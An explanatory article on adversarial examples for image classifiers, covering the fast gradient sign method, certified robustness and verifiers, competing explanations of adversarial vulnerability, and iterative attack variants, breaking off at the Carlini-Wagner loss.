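# The fast gradient sign method and certified robustness: how attacks and formal proofs measure the same image classifier

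## Adversarial perturbations and the two ways of testing for them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Someone who knows an ordinarily trained network can make it mislabel a picture, often with high confidence, by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. This change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have studied this weakness intensively since 2013.

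Researchers measure this weakness in two ways. They can attack the network by searching for a harmful perturbation. The best-known attack that takes little computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the network's error fastest. They can also run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no harmful perturbation exists up to a given size. The two methods can give very different figures for the same network.

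### From pixels to scores

A computer holds a picture as a list of numbers. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every entry lies between 0 and 1. A grey picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Papers on the subject tend to call every one of these numbers a pixel, so a colour picture has three times as many "pixels" as a photographer would expect. Four collections of labelled pictures come up again and again:

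- MNIST: handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28, ten classes, 784 numbers per picture.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32, ten classes, 3,072 numbers.
- TinyImageNet: colour photographs, 64 by 64, 200 classes, 12,288 numbers.
- ImageNet: colour photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks usually receive at 224 by 224, or 150,528 numbers.

Write x for the list of numbers and n for its length. A classifier is then a function f that turns x into one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. Suppose x shows a cat, and the scores are 5.0 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and less for everything else. The network is right, with 1.2 to spare. That difference is the margin. With y for the correct class,

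$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

and a negative margin means that the network misclassifies the picture.

Training also uses a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is computed by converting the scores into probabilities that sum to one and taking the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

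The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is a list of n numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss changes if that pixel alone gets brighter. Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and the same algorithm can find the gradient with respect to the pixels with little computation. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss the most, at least for very small changes.

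A higher loss usually means a smaller margin, but not always. With ten classes, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 and another class 0.51 misclassifies the image with a loss of 0.71, while a network that gives the correct class 0.12 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classifies it correctly with a loss of 2.12. Many attacks try to increase the loss because its gradient is convenient. Verifiers generally use the margin because its sign alone determines whether the prediction is correct.

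### The discovery of adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, traces them to work from 2004 on attacking the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. Two groups independently extended the idea in 2013 with gradient-based optimisation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by one of these groups (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), introduced the term "adversarial examples".

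Given a picture x and a wrong label, they sought the shortest change r that would make the network assign that label to x + r, with every pixel staying between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the length of r and the loss measured against the wrong label. The method worked on small MNIST networks and on AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet network. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the human eye could not tell the altered ImageNet pictures from the originals.

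Random noise is much less effective than computed perturbations. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough noise to MNIST digits to make them barely readable to people, the network still classified about half of them correctly, but far smaller computed perturbations made it misclassify every one. Computed perturbations are more effective because their effects on the network's scores add up across hundreds of pixels, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Perturbations computed for one network also often transferred to others, fooling networks with a different architecture or different training data.

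The same paper contains an early version of the opposite test. It derives an upper limit on how much each layer of a network can magnify a change in its input. The product of these limits caps how far any small change to the pixels can move the scores. A low enough cap rules out adversarial examples, but a high cap doesn't show whether they exist, because the real effect may be much smaller.

### Perturbation size and local robustness

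A perturbation δ is the difference between the altered picture and the original, pixel by pixel. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which combines the changes across the whole picture. ε is the largest perturbation size that a test allows, and if a paper doesn't specify a norm, ε usually refers to ℓ∞.

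An 8-bit file stores 256 brightness levels, so a step of 1/255 is one grey level. Setting ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) lets every pixel move by up to eight levels in either direction, so a pixel stored as 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by eight levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The same ε allows a length of about 12.2 on an ImageNet picture, which has many more pixels. A value of ε is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the pixels. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, for instance, measure it after the network has rescaled the picture.

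The pictures within ε of x in the ℓ∞ norm form a box with x at its centre, trimmed wherever a pixel would leave the range from 0 to 1. A network is locally robust at x if it gives every picture in that box the same, correct class:

$$\arg\max_j f_j(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in [0,1]^n \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

*SoK*, a survey of provable robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), recasts this as the minimisation problem of finding the picture in the box with the smallest margin. If that margin is positive, the margin is positive everywhere in the box, so the property holds.

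The definition assumes that no image in the box belongs to another class, which is plausible when each pixel of a photograph can change by at most eight grey levels, but less so as ε grows. It also leaves out most of what an attacker could do in practice, such as rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this model of the attacker "highly limited". They still defend it, because it is precise enough to work with and a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

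### Searching for a counterexample, or proving that none exists

The box holds too many pictures to check one by one. At ε = 8/255 each pixel value can take up to 17 levels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values, so the box can hold as many as 17 to the power of 3,072 pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits. Random sampling hardly helps, because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure.

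An attack uses the gradient to search where a failure is most likely. Finding one picture in the box with a negative margin proves that the network is not robust there, since anyone can run the network on that picture and see the wrong label. If the attack finds none, the evaluator knows only that this particular search, with its starting point, step size and number of steps, did not find a failure. Doldo and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats small gradient steps, against an undefended ImageNet network. At ε = 4/255 it needed a median of three steps per picture, but they report that some pictures can take thousands of steps before the network misclassifies them. An evaluator who stopped at a hundred steps would have wrongly counted those pictures as robust.

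Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. In 2025, NIST still described the field as having a history of defences that withstand weak attacks but fail against stronger ones. Some networks exhibit gradient masking, in which their gradients point attacks in the wrong direction even though the adversarial examples still exist.

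A verifier instead computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole box, by passing ranges of values through the network rather than single pictures. If the bound is positive, the proof covers every perturbation up to ε, including those that no attack has tried. If it is negative, Li and colleagues point out that either the network fails somewhere in the box or the bound is too loose. For example, if the smallest margin in the box is 0.4 but the verifier can only show that it is above −0.3, the network is robust at that picture but the verifier has not proved it.

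A verifier is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. This can take very long, because the exact problem is NP-complete for common networks, and the worst-case running time of known methods rises steeply as the network grows. The annual competition for verifiers therefore has to allow for unfinished runs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool earned ten points for a correct proof, ten for a valid counterexample and none for answering "unknown" or running out of time.

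### Four accuracies and their order

Both tests deal with one picture at a time. To describe a whole network, researchers run them over a set of test images and report a percentage. Four percentages matter:

- Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly as they stand.
- Accuracy under attack is the share that it classifies correctly both before and after a named attack.
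- True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly for every perturbation up to ε.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proven that this holds for every perturbation up to ε.

Only true robust accuracy describes the network alone. The attack and the verifier each leave a mark on their own figure, and they push it in opposite directions. Take an image with a proof from a sound verifier. Every picture in its box gets the right label, so the image also counts towards true robust accuracy. Now take any image that counts towards true robust accuracy. Whatever picture the attack produces lies in the box, so the network labels it correctly, and the image counts towards accuracy under attack as well. Hence

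$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

and clean accuracy sits above all of them. The middle term is the one that everybody wants and that, in general, nobody can compute at reasonable cost. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) therefore uses certified accuracy as a cautious stand-in for it. Papers that report "robust accuracy" often mean accuracy under attack, which errs the other way.

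The ordering holds only if both tests use the same images, norm and ε, and if the attack stays inside the box. The proofs must also be sound, because a false proof adds an image to the certified count that does not belong there. Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer on difficult instances. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict. One of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, consists of artificial problems. Its designers planted counterexamples in some of them where PGD has trouble finding them, so a tool that claims a proof on one of those problems has a bug.

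An image should count as robust only if the network classifies the original correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this requirement, and that some count any change of label as a successful attack, even if the first label was wrong. Under the same looser rule, a proof would count an image as robust if the network gives it the same wrong label throughout the box. For example, a network might classify 80 of 100 images correctly, 50 of them robustly, and give another 10 the same wrong label everywhere in the box. A perfect verifier that checks only for a constant label would pass 60 images, while a perfect attack would leave only 50 correctly classified. The proven accuracy would then appear to exceed the accuracy under attack. A loose count does less harm on the attack side. Counting images that were wrong before the attack but right afterwards inflates the measured accuracy,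 but the result is still an upper bound, though a looser one.

For these reasons, an accuracy percentage means little without the conditions it was measured under. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90 per cent accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full access to the network. Even then, the figure describes only a sample of pictures. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, certified accuracy over the whole population of pictures is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the norm limit, but researchers measure certified accuracy on a finite test set.

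Verification can leave a network's true robust accuracy uncertain, as in the results Ladner and colleagues report for two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. Both networks were trained with methods designed to make robustness easier to prove, and a leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The smaller network has a clean accuracy of 83.54 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58 per cent of the images. If all the other cases ended in a counterexample, its true robust accuracy is between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent. The wider network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28 per cent, but the verifier timed out on 14.33 per cent of the images, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, either network could be the more robust one, even though the smaller has the higher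 certified accuracy.

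## The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack on image classifiers, in 2014. They derived it by treating a neural network as if it were linear close to a given picture, so it is exact for a linear classifier and an approximation otherwise. For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM and a proof always give the same robust accuracy.

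### Deriving the step

Write J(x, y) for the loss on a picture x whose correct class is y, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation η,

$$J(x+\eta,\,y) \;\approx\; J(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\eta_i$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no η_i exceeds ε in either direction. Each pixel appears in only one term, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. A term g_i η_i is largest when η_i has the same sign as g_i and the full size ε. Hence

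$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

where sign returns +1, −1 or 0 for each pixel. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries.

FGSM ignores the size of each gradient entry because the ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. A pixel with a gradient of 0.001 therefore moves as far as one with a gradient of 10. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, so the best step is εg/‖g‖₂, which changes the pixels with the steepest gradients most. Descriptions sometimes confuse the two. The manual for CleverHans, an early software library of attacks (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*), gives the FGSM formula without the sign function, which describes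 a different attack.

In full, the algorithm is:

1. Run the network on x and compute the loss for the correct class.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient for every pixel.
3. Add ε to each pixel with a positive gradient and subtract ε from each pixel with a negative one.
4. Clip the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
5. Run the network on the new picture and check the label.

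Clipping only moves a pixel back towards its original value, so the image stays inside the box. If ε is a whole number of grey levels and x came from an 8-bit file, the new image can also be saved as an 8-bit file without rounding. The attack takes two runs of the network and one backpropagation.

FGSM can fail for two reasons. The loss of a deep network curves, so the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the box. A higher loss also doesn't always produce a wrong label, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. They add that the method doesn't look for the smallest perturbation that works. It changes each pixel it moves by the full ε, even when a tenth of that would be enough.

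### Why the attack is exact for a linear classifier

With two classes, a single score is enough. Label the classes +1 and −1, let the score be w·x + b, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score. The margin is then y(w·x + b). Over all perturbations of size at most ε, the smallest margin is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

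No perturbation can lower the margin by more than ε‖w‖₁, because pixel i changes the margin by y w_i δ_i, which is never below −ε|w_i|. The perturbation δ = −εy sign(w) lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, because it makes every pixel contribute −ε|w_i|.

FGSM produces exactly this perturbation. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, has the loss log(1 + exp(−margin)). The gradient of this loss with respect to x is −yw times a positive number, so its sign is −y sign(w).

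The verifier's lower bound therefore equals the margin that the attack reaches, so every image gets either a proof or a counterexample, and certified accuracy, true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack are all equal. Dividing the unperturbed image's margin by ‖w‖₁ gives its certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which it is provably safe. With clipping, a pixel near 0 or 1 may have less than ε of room to move, which shrinks its term in the bound, but FGSM still finds the exact minimum.

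The worst-case margin of a linear classifier with ten classes can still be computed exactly, but a single FGSM step may not find it. Each rival class j has its own worst-case margin, computed with w_y − w_j in place of w, and the smallest of these nine margins is the classifier's worst case. The gradient of the loss combines all nine rivals into one direction, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that usually no single perturbation aligns with every class's weights. An evaluator can find the exact minimum by taking one signed step against each rival separately.

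### A case with 3,072 inputs, and the effect of noise

Take a two-class linear classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures, with 3,072 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.01. Then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, and at ε = 8/255 the score can move by

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.0314 \times 30.72 \approx 0.96$$

An image with a margin of 1.2 still has a margin of 0.24 after the perturbation and is provably safe. Its certified radius is 1.2/30.72, or about 0.039, which is just under ten grey levels. For an image with a margin of 0.8, the margin falls to −0.16, and FGSM produces the perturbed image that the classifier gets wrong.

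If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by the same 8/255, the average change in the margin is zero, and the typical change is the standard deviation, ε‖w‖₂. If every weight has an absolute value of exactly 0.01, the typical change is about 0.017, roughly 1/55 of the effect of FGSM. The factor of 55 is the square root of the number of pixels, 3,072, because aligned changes add up in proportion to that number and random ones in proportion to its square root. For an ImageNet picture, the factor would be about 388. Even an image with a margin of 0.1 lies almost six standard deviations from the boundary, so a random pattern would push it across less than once in ten million tries.

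Noise is just as inefficient for training a network to resist the attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM images, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network trained without noise.

### The results of 2014

The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, labelled the original correctly but labelled the FGSM version a gibbon with high confidence. The perturbation size was 0.007 on the network's pixel scale, or one grey level in an 8-bit file.

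Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates over whole test sets. Softmax regression extends logistic regression to ten classes. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds only to pictures close to a stored pattern.

| Classifier | Test images | ε | Error after FGSM | Mean confidence when wrong |
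|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The logistic regression had misclassified only 1.6 per cent of the unperturbed 3s and 7s. Since FGSM is exact for that model, no verifier could have certified more than the 1 per cent of digits it still classified correctly under attack over the same box. For the maxout network, the 10.6 per cent still classified correctly under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

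An ε of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, a change anybody can see. The justification was that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 figure can't be compared directly with later results at 8/255 because preprocessing had changed the pixel scale.

### The linear explanation

From these results Goodfellow and colleagues built an account of why adversarial examples exist at all. A year earlier Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they lie in improbable pockets scattered densely among ordinary pictures, as the rational numbers lie among the reals, and many researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The new account blamed linearity instead. Its steps are these:

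1. Digital pictures have limited precision. An 8-bit file discards anything finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two pictures differently if every pixel differs by less than that.
2. In a linear classifier with n inputs and mean absolute weight a, a perturbation of ε per pixel can move the score by εan. Its ℓ∞ norm stays at ε however many pixels there are, while its effect grows with n. With enough pixels, changes too small to see add up to a different label.
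3. Deep networks are close to linear, because designers want them to be easy to train. The popular rectified linear unit, for instance, passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.
4. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. A perturbation that lines up with the weights of one network will therefore tend to line up with those of another, and adversarial examples transfer.

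FGSM's success is evidence of near-linearity, as is the finding that a maxout network's class scores changed along almost straight lines as ε grew in the FGSM direction. The wrong labels also persisted over wide ranges of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. But iterative attacks find failures in deep networks that FGSM misses, whereas recomputing the gradient after a first step would gain nothing on an exactly linear two-class model. The linear approximation is therefore good enough for an attack but does not hold across the whole box of allowed perturbations.

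"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the claim about similar weights by running adversarial examples made for a maxout network through two shallow models. Where both models were wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time, and the much less linear RBF network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. The paper concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the transfer, but not all of it. An attack on an average of twelve separately trained networks produced an error rate of 91.1 per cent. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging should have removed most of them.

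The experiments give the least support to the part of the argument that relies on limited precision. Of the 2014 results, only the panda example used a perturbation as small as one grey level. The MNIST perturbation was 64 grey levels, so those results show that small changes add up, but not that the classifier responds to changes below the precision of the picture.

### Boundary tilting

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the claim about dimension. They argued that the change in the score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, so the ratio stays the same. They trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s, once at 28 by 28 pixels and once on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Causing 99 per cent of the test digits to be misclassified required a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of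 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every picture has 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. By the formula above, every picture has a certified radius of about 0.5, even though the classifier has 10,000 inputs. To push a picture with a black half across the boundary, an attack has to turn that half grey, and people would then hesitate over its class too.

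This objection refutes the claim that high dimension alone makes a classifier vulnerable, but the arithmetic of FGSM still holds. An image is vulnerable when ε‖w‖₁ exceeds its margin. Extra pixels raise ‖w‖₁, but they raise the margin in proportion if they carry the class signal as well as the original pixels did, as they do in enlarged digits. They make the classifier more vulnerable when it puts weight on them but they add little to the margin.

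Tanay and Griffin proposed an explanation for why a classifier would do that. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. Training determines how the boundary between two classes divides the pictures, but the boundary can still tilt steeply along a direction in which they barely vary without changing many labels. In their example, the variance is 1 along one direction and a millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 10 to 90 per cent of a right angle relabels only 0.2 per cent of the data, but leaves a typical picture roughly a sixth as far from the boundary as before.

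They traced the tilt to overfitting. Under strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, a linear classifier's adversarial perturbations looked like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. With weak regularisation, the classifier fitted its training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and its perturbations were faint and noise-like, much like GoogLeNet's. In an extreme case, they rescaled the data so that directions with almost no variance counted as much as the rest. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5 per cent, but perturbations of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ changed its labels.

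Their extension from linear classifiers to deep networks was a hypothesis, and they said they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is also evidence against overfitting as the general cause because, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, there is no obvious reason why networks that overfit in different ways should make the same mistakes. The geometric idea does not depend on overfitting, however, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples works by undoing the tilt.

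### Non-robust features

A quite different account starts from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

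A feature can predict the label on ordinary pictures even though an attacker can reverse the prediction. Suppose that a certain pixel has an average brightness of 0.51 in pictures of cats and 0.49 in pictures of dogs. Its brightness is weak evidence of the class, and an attacker can reverse that evidence with a change of 8/255 (about 0.031), which is larger than the gap between the two averages. A classifier that adds up the evidence from thousands of such pixels can be accurate and still fail completely under FGSM. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the classifier from using them.

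In their main experiment, they picked a new class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, often at random, and added a small adversarial perturbation that made a standard network predict that class. They then relabelled the picture with the new class, so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on this collection still did well on the original, correctly labelled test images. It could have learned the right associations only from the perturbations, so these must have contained patterns that real pictures of those classes share.

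In the opposite experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy under attack. When they rebuilt the pictures from a standard network's features instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

These results are strong evidence that overfitting isn't the full explanation, since a pattern that helps on new test images isn't peculiar to the training set. They also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data will learn the same patterns. They are consistent with the linear account, which describes how small changes add up but not why training puts weight where it does.

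The replies have narrowed the claim. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues cite these examples and accept that vulnerability can have other causes. Researchers also disagree about whether non-robust features are real properties of the objects in the pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, treats them as genuinely predictive patterns that people may be unable to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested them in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from pictures without labels. The features were of little use there, and the team concluded that they are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

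### Superposition

Since 2025 the debate has turned to the network's internal representations. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if some of these directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates the others that overlap with it. On ordinary pictures few features are active, so the interference is small. But an attacker can activate many weakly interfering features at once, and their small effects add up, just as the effects of small pixel changes do in the linear account.

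Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, apart from a dip at one arrangement of the features, and training on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. They could not manipulate superposition in a real image network, so they counted active features instead. In the last stage of an ImageNet network, a clean picture activated 126 features on average, a picture altered by PGD activated 351, and one altered by FGSM activated 128. By this measure, interference deep in the network may help explain how PGD fools it, but there is little sign of such interference with FGSM.

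In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) could calculate the best attack on their artificial networks in advance. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When a network had enough dimensions to keep its features apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Interference between features explains attacks on real images less well. On CIFAR-10, they compared the overlap between classes inside a network with the structure of successful attacks. The correlation was 0.89 when they forced ten classes through two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, where attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that no single explanation covers every case. They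 argue that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap between them. In an artificial dataset where the experimenters chose in advance which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. There is no such list of robust features for photographs, and the paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

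## Variants of the attack and why one step is a weak test

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original picture, and then moves every pixel by the full ε. Most later gradient attacks keep that move and change one of its settings, so a single update rule covers them:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\, d(g_t)\big), \qquad g_t = \nabla_x L(x_t)$$

Here L is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, d turns the gradient into a direction, α is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest image within the limit. FGSM starts from x, uses cross-entropy as L and the sign function as d, sets α to ε, and stops after one step. Each gradient requires one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, so the number of gradients is a fair measure of how much computation an attack needs.

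| Variant | Change to the rule | Gradients per picture |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 fast gradient method | d(g) = g/‖g‖₂, with a limit on the ℓ2 length | 1 |
| One-step targeted attack | L is minus the loss for a chosen wrong class | 1 |
| FGSM with a random start | x₀ is a random picture near x | 1 |
| Iterated FGSM | T steps, with α smaller than ε | T |
| PGD with restarts | T steps from a random x₀, repeated R times | T × R |
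| Momentum | d uses a running sum of past gradients | T |

### What the variants are for

The ℓ2 method is the counterpart of FGSM for a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length.

A targeted attack subtracts ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_target)) from the image, which lowers the loss for a wrong class instead of raising it for the right one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and an untargeted attack on it can succeed by changing the predicted label from one dog breed to another. Choosing an unlikely target rules out such small errors.

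Tramèr and colleagues added a random start to the attack in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The attacker first moves every pixel up or down at random by part of ε, computes the gradient there, and uses the rest of ε for a sign step. This helps when the gradient is misleading at the original picture but more informative a short distance away, and the attack still needs only one gradient computation.

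Iterated FGSM recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one grey level per step, which required 10 gradients at ε = 8 grey levels and 20 at ε = 16. Plain FGSM produced an error rate of 63 to 69 per cent on an undefended ImageNet network, while an iterated attack targeting the least likely class could exceed 99 per cent.

PGD, in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, adds a random starting point inside the box. An iterated attack can get stuck where every small step lowers the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere in the box. Repeating the attack from new random points reduces that risk, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. Running twenty steps from each of ten starting points requires 200 gradient computations per image.

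Dong and colleagues added momentum in 2018. Their attack keeps a running sum of gradients, each divided by its ℓ1 norm, and steps in the direction of the sum's sign:

$$s_{t+1} = \mu s_t + \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The sum damps zigzags between steps and needs no extra gradients. Its main purpose was to make iterated perturbations transfer better to other networks, which they tend to do poorly. Kurakin and colleagues took pictures that fooled one network with perturbations of 16 grey levels and tried them on a second copy, trained from different random weights. Of the FGSM pictures, 56 per cent also fooled the copy, compared with 46 per cent for iterated FGSM and 13 per cent for the iterated least-likely-class attack. The iterated attacks may transfer less well because many steps fit the perturbation to one set of weights.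 FGSM can therefore be the better choice for an attacker who has no access to the target network, though it is a poor choice for an evaluator who does.

### Curvature

FGSM tests a single point on the edge of the box. Suppose that the margin of some picture, at distance t along the FGSM direction, is

$$m(t) = 0.3 - 60t + 2400t^2$$

At t = 8/255 the margin is 0.78, so FGSM with ε = 8/255 leaves the picture correctly classified, with a larger margin than before. At t = 3/255 the margin is −0.07, so the network fails inside the box, but FGSM misses this failure because it goes straight to t = 8/255. An attack that takes steps of one grey level and checks the label after each would find it. FGSM can miss a counterexample in this way even when the network has only a handful of units.

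Real networks show the same effect. The undefended network that Kurakin and colleagues tested was correct on 27.2 per cent of pictures under the one-step least-likely-class attack at ε = 8 grey levels, and on 29.5 per cent at ε = 16. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because the larger box contains the smaller one.

### Saturated gradients and margin-based losses

Cross-entropy can also leave the attacker with no gradient at all. If p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j, then

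$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j \nabla_x f_j - (1-p_y)\nabla_x f_y$$

As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient in this formula approaches zero. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so small values alone do not affect it, but a computer rounds values that are small enough to exactly zero. For example, the picture of a cat has a score of 5.0 for "cat" and 3.8 for "dog". If we multiply all the network's scores by 100, the network still makes the same decision on every picture, but "cat" now leads by 120, and the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient is zero, its sign is zero, and FGSM returns the original picture.

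Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by dropping the probabilities. Their loss is the margin with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}}(x) = \max_{j\neq y} f_j(x) - f_y(x) = -m(x)$$

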